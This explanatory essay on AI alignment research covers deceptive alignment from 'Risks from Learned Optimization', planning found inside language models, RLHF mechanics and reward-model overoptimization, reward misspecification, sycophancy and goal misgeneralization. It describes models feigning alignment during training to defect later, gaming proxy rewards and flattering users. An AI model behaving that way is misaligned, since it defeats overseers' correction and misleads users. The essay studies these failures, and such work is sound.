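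The robot's objective must also extend beyond the next parameter update. If it cares only about the present run, it has no reason to give up B now to reach B later, so it goes straight to B and training corrects it. Reinforcement learning often counts reward only within an episode, meaning one run of a task, so it isn't obvious why a learned goal would extend further. "Risks from Learned Optimization" concedes that the conditions for such goals are unclear, but considers the goals most plausible when the training setup encourages them, for example because actions in one episode permanently affect later ones.

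Next, the model needs to know that training is selecting it for some objective, and roughly what that objective is. It might learn this gradually, since each piece of information could improve its score, or it could find the information in its input. The paper gives the example of a model that forecasts technology stocks and receives data about current AI systems, from which it may learn something about its own situation. Developers could try to withhold such information, but many useful systems will need access to it.

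The model must also expect the threat of modification to end. This expectation doesn't have to be correct, so a model could behave deceptively while waiting for an opportunity that never comes. It can't easily learn by trial and error during training that training will end, so it would have to reason its way to that conclusion or start with some expectation that training won't last forever.

Even if a deceptive model is possible, gradient descent may not find one. A model with the right objective can earn the same reward without using computation to look for chances to defect, which is the paper's term for ending the deception and pursuing its own goal. A partly deceptive model also loses reward if it tries to pursue both its own goal and the training objective, or if it defects too early. Training may then correct its objective before it becomes good at deception.

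The paper gives several reasons why training might produce a deceptive model. Many wrong objectives fit the training data, so one of them may be simpler than the right one. A deceptive model may also need to store less information, because it can look up parts of the base objective in its environment. And gradient descent makes only a small correction after each mistake, so the model might learn what the base objective is before training has changed its own. After that, the model performs well on the base objective in order to deceive, so training changes its goal little, and the goal can become fixed.

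Training may not correct the model's objective. After a failed defection, an update could instead improve the model's planning so that it avoids detectable mistakes. Hubinger and colleagues call this analysis speculative, and they give reasons on both sides without estimating which effects are larger. The conclusion requires all these conditions to hold at once, so it is much less certain than the simpler claim that a network can learn a proxy.

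### What was new, and what was conjecture

Arbital and Christiano had already expressed much of the underlying worry. Hubinger and colleagues named it inner alignment and separated it from outer alignment.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" also stated that a perfect training objective would not be enough, because a mesa-optimizer could behave badly "even if optimizing the correct reward function was known to be safe". So even if one of the remedies from 2016 to 2018 had fully succeeded, designers would still have needed to make sure that training produced a system that pursued the objective. The same applies to objectives that would make a system accept human correction, because the trained network might not share those objectives.

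The paper was right that training cannot separate two objectives that lead to the same behaviour throughout training, as with the window robot. But its argument also included conjectures that ordinary training would produce networks that search, that their objectives would be coherent, and that some would become deceptive. The paper presented no experiments of its own. It said that machine learning systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and that nobody knew whether future systems would.

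The paper's conclusion allowed that inner alignment might not matter. If advanced systems are very unlikely to become mesa-optimizers, and developers don't build mesa-optimizers on purpose, there is no inner alignment problem to solve. If mesa-optimizers are likely but preventable, it may be better to train systems that don't search at all. An imperfect training objective might then be less dangerous, because the system would not pursue it to extremes. If mesa-optimizers are likely and hard to prevent, both inner and outer alignment become critical.

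### What researchers have found inside language models

Later experiments on goal misgeneralization tested behaviour, so they did not show whether an agent searches internally. More recent work has looked for planning inside language models, which generate text a piece at a time. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "accountant" next, a model must first write "an", so its choice between "a" and "an" can show whether it has already selected the later word.

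They tested models from the Qwen-3 family. The smallest always chose "a", while the model with 14 billion parameters correctly chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. They found features (patterns of activity that stand for a concept) in the models for the planned word. Switching these features off made the models worse at choosing "an", and amplifying them helped models that had failed. This is better evidence than finding the word encoded in the network, because it shows that the network uses the word.

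When Hanna and Ameisen asked the models to complete rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. They contrast this with a 2025 result on Claude 3.5 Haiku. After a line about a carrot, it wrote a line ending in "rabbit", and researchers could change both the rhyme and the words leading up to it by intervening on the model's representation of the rhyming word. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, solved the same kind of rhyming task by improvising.

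Language models sometimes choose an endpoint before they write the words that lead to it. This is a simple form of planning, but it falls short of the 2019 definition, which requires a search through alternatives using an internal objective. A chess-playing network comes closer. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) mentions 2024 research that found evidence of learned look-ahead in such a network, but leaves open whether language models have similar mechanisms when they write freely. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) also says there is limited evidence that language models plan whole responses.

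Evidence of a stable objective is harder to find. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grid mazes to a goal square. They could recover a rough map, including the goal's location, and plans several moves long from the model's internal activity. When the model needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

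The experimenters had given the model its goal in the prompt, so the result shows that a language model can represent a goal and act on it for the length of a task, but not that training gave it a lasting objective of its own. The useless key also suggests that the model pursued the stated goal imperfectly. *ParaScopes* (2025) summarizes work by Marks and colleagues as showing that models can represent goal states that guide what they write. Such a goal state could still be temporary, whereas a deceptive model would need one that lasted through further training.

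Some researchers doubt that the known cases of wrongly learned goals are much evidence of catastrophic risk. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that none is nearly as severe as the arguments for catastrophe require, and that many involve very simple systems. It adds that current language models can easily explain why the goals learned in these experiments are mistaken. This is some evidence that the models understand the intended goals, but the 2019 argument concerns models that understand the intended goal and pursue another.

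*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* separates the risk by stage of training. It argues that pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, is increasingly unlikely to create a coherent misaligned model by itself. Its author had earlier given a higher probability, 20 to 25%, to a catastrophe from extensive reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods. Such tasks could reward gathering resources and power, and they are the most natural place to look for the long-lasting goals that deceptive alignment requires.

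## Why was training on human feedback read as progress on specifying goals?

Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a good objective would not be enough to align an AI system. Meanwhile, other researchers were making good objectives easier to specify. By 2022, they had extended reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) from simulated robots to a commercial language model.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

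In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents that never saw a task's real reward. A person watched pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and the agent was trained on its scores. As the agent improved, people compared clips of its new behaviour, and the reward model learned from those comparisons too.

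They asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare two clips consistently than to give each one a consistent score. To get scores from comparisons, they used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [ exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) ]

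Suppose a clip of a clean backflip scores 2 and a clip of a stumble scores 1. The probability that a person prefers the backflip is e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other.

Training adjusts the reward model to minimize

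loss = −E[ log P(chosen output preferred to rejected output) ]

where the average runs over all the comparisons that people have made. If the person picks the backflip, the loss on that comparison is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If she picks the stumble, the loss is −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31, and training changes the scores by more. The 2017 version also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since they make some mistakes even when one clip is far better.

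The reward model saves people a lot of time. An agent may need thousands of hours of practice, and nobody can watch all of it, but a reward model can score every moment. In these experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

Later work on language models added a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy begins as a network that can already write text, and training maximizes

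R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the policy being trained and π₀ is the starting model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If training makes an answer more likely than it was under the starting model, the logarithm is positive and the reward for that answer falls.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave several reasons for this penalty in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. It keeps the answers varied and similar to the text the reward model was trained on. In tasks where people judged only style, it also kept the passages coherent and on topic.

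Ziegler and colleagues also gave the formula for the policy that would be best under this kind of reward:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

Perfect training would therefore reweight the answers the starting model could already give. With β = 0.1, if one answer scores 0.3 more than another, training would multiply its probability relative to the other's by e³, or about 20. An answer the starting model would almost never give would remain rare unless its score were very high.

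### From a backflip to a commercial product

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on tasks whose real reward they knew but hid from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough for the agent to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on the real reward. On seven Atari games, which were harder, agents trained with 5,500 human comparisons learned substantially on most but often fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

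Human feedback sometimes worked better than the real reward. In the driving game Enduro, an agent trying random moves rarely passes another car, so it has little reward to learn from. People tended to favour clips in which the agent got closer to passing, so it could start learning sooner.

The backflip had no ready-made reward. One researcher compared about 900 pairs of clips in less than an hour, and from these a simulated one-legged robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. The evidence for these behaviours is video, because there was no true score to check them against. For the Atari games, the researchers estimated that about 5,000 comparisons took around five hours of work, worth $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing cost about $25.

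Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language, training a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to continue passages from books in a happy tone or with vivid description. In each comparison, a person picked the best of four continuations. People preferred the model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the same model without that training 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 comparisons brought no clear gain. Summarizing worked less well, because even with 60,000 comparisons the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source.

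In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to summarization with larger models and closer supervision of the labelers who compared summaries. They trained the labelers with detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. The final dataset held 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and many of these comparisons included a summary written by the post's author.

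People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to those Reddit users had written of their own posts 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger, which had only learned to imitate human-written summaries, 43% of the time. Some of the gain came from length, since the RLHF models wrote longer summaries. But after a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model about 65% of the time. The RLHF models also summarized news articles well, although they had been trained only on Reddit posts.

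*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to almost anything a customer might ask. OpenAI started from GPT-3, its largest language model at the time, and hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, and each set gave up to 36 pairs for training the reward model. OpenAI then trained the policy on the reward model's scores, with the drift penalty, and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

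Labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, though it was no less biased. Training the largest version with RLHF took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

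The comparison with GPT-3 slightly overstates the method's benefit. GPT-3 had learned to continue web pages, not to follow instructions, and when the researchers gave it a prompt with well-chosen examples, InstructGPT's win rate against it fell from 85% to 71%. Some of the remaining gain came from imitating the contractors' answers, before any reinforcement learning. Much of the result therefore reflects useful ability that GPT-3 already had and that took little training to bring out.

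In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that InstructGPT had become the default on the company's commercial service, and said its techniques came from alignment research. By 2023, RLHF was a key part of training GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. In 2025 and 2026, it is one of several training stages. Developers also train on ratings from AI models, and for mathematics and programming they often reward answers that pass an automatic check.

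### Why this seemed to answer the older fear

In 2016, OpenAI suggested that a little human feedback might have stopped its boat-racing game agent from circling a lagoon for points instead of finishing the race. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) offered a practical way to give that feedback, and the designers would not have needed to foresee this behavior.

Christiano and colleagues had this kind of failure in mind. They cited Bostrom's book and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as examples of recent concern about misaligned objectives, and wrote that communicating people's actual objectives to agents would be "a significant step towards addressing these concerns". They also described their method as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the person can communicate only by stating preferences. MIRI had doubted that anyone knew how to build such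 a system, and this method was a simple working example.

The public announcements made stronger claims. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described removing "the need for humans to write goal functions" as one step towards safe AI. DeepMind (2017), which collaborated on the research, said the method removed the need to specify a goal in advance, and that this was important because a slightly wrong goal could lead to dangerous behaviour.

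The language experiments gave more direct evidence, because they compared human feedback with automatic measures that were reasonable stand-ins for what people wanted. Ziegler and colleagues trained one model on human judgements of happiness and another on scores from a program that had learned to recognize positive product reviews. People preferred the first model's text 77% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues compared a reward model learned from human feedback with ROUGE, a standard measure that counts how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. People preferred the summaries produced by training on the reward model.

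Pretraining strengthened the argument. In 2016 many researchers imagined that advanced AI would come from agents that learned from scratch in games and simulations. Such an agent would learn how to win but little about people, so its designers would have had to teach it what people value as well as make it act accordingly. A language model has already been trained on a vast amount of text about what people like, fear, promise and regret. Ziegler and colleagues built their reward model on top of the language model because judging text requires understanding language. They suggested that the happiness task may have needed so few comparisons because such models can learn to recognize sentiment from very few examples, as earlier work had found.

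A few thousand comparisons can point a network towards happiness if it already has some concept of it, though they could hardly teach that concept to an untrained network. This fits the optimal-policy formula, in which the reward shifts probability among answers that the starting model has already learned to produce. Ouyang and colleagues saw hints that InstructGPT's instruction-following was fairly general. The model could often follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although both were rare in its feedback data. This observation was qualitative, and the model sometimes replied in English to a French request.

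Soares had distinguished knowing what people value from being motivated by it. Pretraining plausibly supplied much of the knowledge, and RLHF seemed to offer a practical way to connect that knowledge to behaviour. But good behaviour on the tested prompts doesn't show what motivates a model. According to the abstract of the 2017 paper, the approach "separates learning the goal from learning the behavior to achieve it". The reward model learns the goal, but a policy trained on its scores could still learn a different one, for the same reasons as the window robot.

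### What the researchers claimed

The experiments support the claim that RLHF makes models do more of what people want on tasks that people can judge. Solving outer alignment would take much more. Developers would have to be able to give a system far more capable than they are an objective that matches what they want, including for work they can't judge.

Human judgements both trained these models and measured their success, which complicates even the weaker claim. Ziegler and colleagues warned that testing a model with the same pool of labelers who trained it shows that it has learned to please them, but not that their judgements capture what the researchers care about. Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this by bringing in labelers who had supplied no training data and who preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original group did. This makes it unlikely that the model had merely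 learned the quirks of a few contractors, but it does not rule out mistakes that most people would make.

Ouyang and colleagues called their results "good news for RLHF as a low-tax alignment technique", meaning that the method was cheap and did little harm to performance on other tasks. They suggested that spending more on aligning existing models would help their customers more than training larger ones. They also wrote that their models were "neither fully aligned nor fully safe", and that their approach did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. They did not claim that their labelers were the right people to ask. The labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and InstructGPT had learned their preferences and those of the researchers who wrote their instructions.

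Jan Leike, who had worked on the 2017 paper at DeepMind and by then helped lead OpenAI's alignment team, made the fullest case for optimism. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he wrote that AI had developed in a direction more favourable to alignment than had first seemed likely. He argued that language models came "preloaded" with knowledge of human preferences and values, and that they didn't start out as agents pursuing their own goals.

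The experiments went better than Leike expected. He had thought it reasonably likely that the 2017 method wouldn't work at all. The summarization experiments convinced him that a system could learn from a fuzzy goal, which mattered because human values are fuzzy. He described InstructGPT's gain as equivalent to making the model more than 100 times larger, when even a fivefold gain would have amazed him.

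Leike's argument also depended on the idea that judging work is easier than doing it. One of his examples was a large machine learning conference, where a paper might take more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours for four reviewers to assess. Two committees reviewing the same papers still agreed on 77% of decisions. If alignment research is also easier to judge than to do, people could supervise AI systems that do the research, even if the systems are better at it. Leike acknowledged that the examples don't prove this, and that work designed to fool a reviewer may be much harder to judge.

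He did not conclude that outer alignment was solved. "Let's not get carried away by this evidence", he wrote, because AI systems weren't yet smarter than people. Failing to align present systems would have been a bad sign, but aligning smarter ones would be a harder test. He said that his own research was mainly on outer alignment, and that most alignment researchers agreed it was critical, though some thought it wasn't the hardest part. OpenAI's official plan from August 2022, *Our approach to alignment research*, was likewise to build a system aligned well enough to help solve "all other alignment problems". In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he described a new four-year project to align superintelligence. OpenAI had committed 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the project, which it would have had little reason to do if it considered the problem solved.

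Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, gave a more guarded account in 2023. He still thought the work had been worthwhile, but mainly because it helped researchers move on to harder problems. Before 2017, he recalled, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. He had always expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people would struggle to evaluate the consequences of an AI system's actions, and a system might behave well until it did something harmful too quickly for anyone to stop it.

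Christiano thought that much of the earlier alignment work dealt with problems RLHF already handles, and that some of it would be necessary only if human feedback were prohibitively expensive. This is close to saying that the fear of 2016 had become less pressing in its original form. But he objected to counting every advance in RLHF as an advance in alignment, and asked for an argument in each case that the work addressed an important failure.

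Christiano also doubted that RLHF had improved products as much as people supposed. A critic replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022. Christiano thought that ChatGPT's conversational format and easy access mattered much more, and that training it to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. If he was right, ChatGPT's public success is weaker evidence for learning from comparisons than it seemed at the time, though training by imitation would still have meant conveying the goal by example instead of writing it down.

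These papers and statements all claimed that people could now convey many everyday goals without writing a reward function, at a cost developers would accept. None claimed that outer alignment was solved. In an online discussion of RLHF, one follower of the field recalled that coding human values into a reward function had seemed hopeless a decade earlier, and called it progress that people now expected large AI developers to use something like RLHF by default.

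## What errors did training on human feedback leave in the reward?

The papers that made RLHF look like progress on specifying goals often also reported cases where the learned reward was wrong. These errors can arise in three ways. The people comparing outputs may be unable to see what matters, they may see it and still prefer the worse output, or they may choose well while the reward model predicts their choices badly. Collecting more comparisons reliably helps only with the third kind of error.

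### A hand that seemed to grasp a ball

In 2017 OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was learning from human comparisons to grasp a ball. The hand moved between the ball and the camera, so on video it only appeared to grasp the ball. The judges rewarded it because they couldn't tell how far the hand was from the ball.

This resembles the camera robot that covered its own lens, except that here the picture misled a person. More people comparing clips from the same camera would have made the same mistake, and the reward model would have learned it more accurately. OpenAI instead added thick white lines to the scene so that judges could estimate depth. This worked because the researchers knew what the judges were missing, which they might not know when people are judging a long computer program or a scientific argument.

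### Labelers who rewarded copying

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarize text using the judgments of labelers who could see the whole source text. Those judgments still taught the models to copy. The models copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. They liked the models' summaries less than those from a program that copied the first three sentences of the source.

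Copying did make the summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each type, the copying model was accurate in 26 for Reddit and 29 for news. A model trained to imitate human-written summaries was accurate in only 8 and 19, and its errors often came from swapping names or combining sentences wrongly. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and didn't mention copying, so to some extent the labelers rewarded what the researchers had asked for.

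But that doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to good summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were using a shortcut. Checking that a sentence appears in an article is much quicker than checking that a paraphrase is faithful.

Collecting more labels averages out judges' random mistakes but doesn't correct for a shortcut that many judges share. Ziegler and colleagues also warned that averaging more votes would not fully deal with ambiguity, such as when every summary has some fault and a judge has to decide which fault matters most. When picking the best of four summaries, two of the researchers agreed about 60% of the time, and a researcher and a labeler agreed less than half the time. Guessing would give 25%. The researchers suggested asking people to describe a problem or propose a correction instead.

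It helped to train and monitor labelers more closely. When Stiennon and colleagues did this in 2020, their labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of paired comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

### When the reward model stops matching the judges

Even a reward model that learns from careful judges can differ from them. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to make small edits that improved summaries, then checked how often other people and the larger reward model preferred the edited versions. Overall, people preferred them 84.1% of the time and the reward model 82.8%. But the reward model had learned to favour length more than people did. When the edits made a summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6%.

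This bias may do little harm when the reward model scores ordinary summaries, but training pushes a policy toward whatever scores highly. To test how much optimization a reward model could withstand, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an early version of theirs, some lightly and some very heavily. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by Reddit users.

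Light training against the reward model improved the summaries. With heavier training, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with summaries that people liked less. Training past the point where the score tracks human preference is called overoptimization. It also happened when training against ROUGE, a word-matching measure, but quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

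More data reduces this kind of error, but slowly. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%.

### How hard can training push a reward model?

Plotting overoptimization precisely would take a huge number of human judgements, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. The paper called this the "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as the better one.

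The researchers then trained "proxy" reward models on these labels, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Each proxy served as the usual reward model, and the gold model stood in for the human judges. This let them optimize answers against a proxy and check the gold score at every stage.

They optimized the proxy's score in two ways. Best-of-n sampling has a language model write n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. Reinforcement learning uses the proxy's scores to train the language model.

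To measure how far either method had moved from the starting model, they used the KL divergence:

KL = E[ log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

This is the logarithm from RLHF's drift penalty, averaged over the answers that the optimized policy π gives, with π₀ again the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, so it is zero when n = 1 and grows slowly after that. Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and found that these formulas fitted the gold score R:

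best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The starting model has a gold score of 0. Roughly, α describes how much optimization helps, and β describes how quickly overoptimization reduces that gain. Both depend on the reward model and the optimization method.

For best-of-n sampling, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2 with a gold score of 1, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. Choosing the best of about 22,000 raises d to 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75. At d = 4, which would take about 24 million answers, the gold score falls back to 0.

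For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, and the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β × d. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = e ≈ 2.72 with a gold score of about 1.36, and the gain disappears at d = e² ≈ 7.39. (These constants make the arithmetic easy. They don't show which method is better.)

A smaller β allows more optimization before the gold score starts to fall. In the best-of-n example, halving β to 0.125 moves the peak from d = 2 to d = 4 and doubles its height. Gao and colleagues found that β fell smoothly as the proxy grew larger. More data also improved the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance.

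The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000. They ran the experiment with n up to 60,000 only after choosing the formula, and it still predicted the results well.

In this setup, the drift penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, so it acted much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

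Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which optimization leads to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Ordinary measurement error, the regressional form of the law, would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but under the paper's assumptions the gold score would keep rising.

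So new comparisons of the answers the policy has started to give should be especially useful. Gao and colleagues calculated, but didn't test, the effect of dividing the distance d into k equal rounds and training a new reward model for each. Under their formula, this adds βd log k to the gold score. In the reinforcement learning example, using two rounds to reach d = 2.72 would raise the gold score from about 1.36 to 2.30. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and it can't hold for very short rounds.

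The design also leaves out the errors of the grasping and copying cases, because the gold model is right by definition and the experiment measures only how badly a proxy fits it. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their results don't capture how labels can also differ from what people intend. They also warned that the formulas might not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

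### A reversed sign and some sudden failures

One failure in Ziegler and colleagues' work came from a coding bug, not from the labelers or the reward model's accuracy. While reorganizing their code, they accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the drift penalty, so the model kept writing natural language while training pushed it towards whatever people liked least. The instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to stop a run that was going wrong.

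A good reward model made this accident worse, and more comparisons would not have helped, because a model that accurately measures what people like also accurately measures what they dislike.

Other rewards are wrong because the people who wrote them specified the wrong objective. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine hand-written proxy rewards in four simulations: road traffic, a COVID outbreak, blood-sugar control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy and scored them with a separate "true" reward. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as agents became more capable, and for four of those five it fell abruptly at a certain size.

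In one traffic task, agents controlled cars joining a highway. The true reward depended on how long everyone's journey took, but the proxy used average speed. Small agents merged the cars, while larger ones stopped them on the ramp so that the highway traffic never had to slow down. For example, if there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, and the car merges and everyone slows to 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If it stays on the ramp and the others drive at 30, the average is 20 × 30 / 21 ≈ 28.6. Blocking the ramp therefore earns a higher proxy reward, even though the stopped car never completes its journey.

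In most of the simulations, including ones where agents exploited the proxy, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated. A developer who checked only that correlation could therefore have missed the problem. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing them with a trusted one, but each detector did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task.

In one version of Riverraid, however, larger agents did better on the true reward as well. In the blood-sugar case, the larger agent reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, so it failed only if the patient cared more about cost than about health risk.

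These sudden failures contrast with the smooth curves that Gao and colleagues found. They also found that a language model with 6 billion parameters overoptimized about as much as one with 1.2 billion. But they compared only two sizes, and their models started from human-written text and answered prompts, whereas Pan and colleagues' agents learned to control simulations. Gao and colleagues' curves are therefore weak evidence that warning signs would appear gradually in other settings.

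### Answers that people like to hear

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. Perez and colleagues reported signs of it in 2022, mostly in simple tests where users stated their views. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for it in more realistic conversations with five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

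"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested AI assistants by asking them factual questions and then challenging their answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. In another test, a user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could reduce accuracy by up to 27%, as happened with Llama 2. When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

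To find out whether human judgements encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. They used GPT-4 to label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and tested how well the features predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, although any single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by at most about 6%. People also tended to prefer more truthful answers.

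When Sharma and colleagues optimized answers against the reward model for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Best-of-n sampling with the same reward model produced more truthful answers when the user in the conversation it scored explicitly asked for the truth. The reward model could apparently distinguish truthful answers better than its ordinary scores suggested.

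A small bias in the judges can have a much larger effect on the trained model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that, under light optimization, a model becomes more sycophantic if its original answers that agree with a person's false belief score higher on average than those that correct it.

For example, suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and judges prefer agreeing answers to corrections 52.5% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.1. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.1/0.1) ≈ 2.72, so the model agrees about 40% of the time. Halving the penalty raises this to about 65%. With β = 0.1, a model that originally agreed 1% of the time would reach only 2.7%, because training has few agreeing answers to amplify.

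More comparisons from the same judges would only measure their 52.5% preference more precisely. Shapira and colleagues instead propose subtracting just enough from the reward for agreeing answers (0.1 in the example) to stop sycophancy from rising. In experiments on several models and datasets, including some where they deliberately added bias, they found that rewards often favoured agreement and that this caused the models' behaviour to drift in every setup they tried.

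The problem reached a very large number of ChatGPT users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model and soon had to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer explanation, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

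This was OpenAI's early assessment and not a controlled experiment, so it doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings. But according to OpenAI, the ratings, which were additional human feedback, may have made the reward worse. OpenAI also uses such ratings to test updates on a small number of users before release, so it can easily miss a flaw that users enjoy. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, expert testers had noticed a problem with the model's behaviour, and OpenAI released the model anyway.

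## What do the experiments on goal misgeneralization show?

An agent can also go wrong when its reward is specified correctly. Two groups of researchers trained systems on correct feedback, then recorded how they behaved when the situation changed. Langosco and colleagues released a first version of their work in 2021, when they called the problem "objective robustness failure", and published the finished paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2022. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) added a broader definition and five new examples.

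### The coin, the cheese and the keys

In the game CoinRun, the agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin, which also ended the level. During training, the coin always lay next to the wall at the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing a few routes. When they then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach, the agent kept running to the right-hand end of the level. This result was consistent across ten training runs.

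An agent that always runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the researchers estimated how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. The trained agent hit the coin more often than that, which suggests the coin had some influence. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent scored nearly the same whether the coin was visible or not.

The failure was easy to prevent once the researchers knew about it. Langosco and colleagues tried placing the coin randomly in up to 20% of training levels. Doing so in just 2%, or about 2,000 levels, made a large difference, and higher percentages helped more. When Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of each level, their agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

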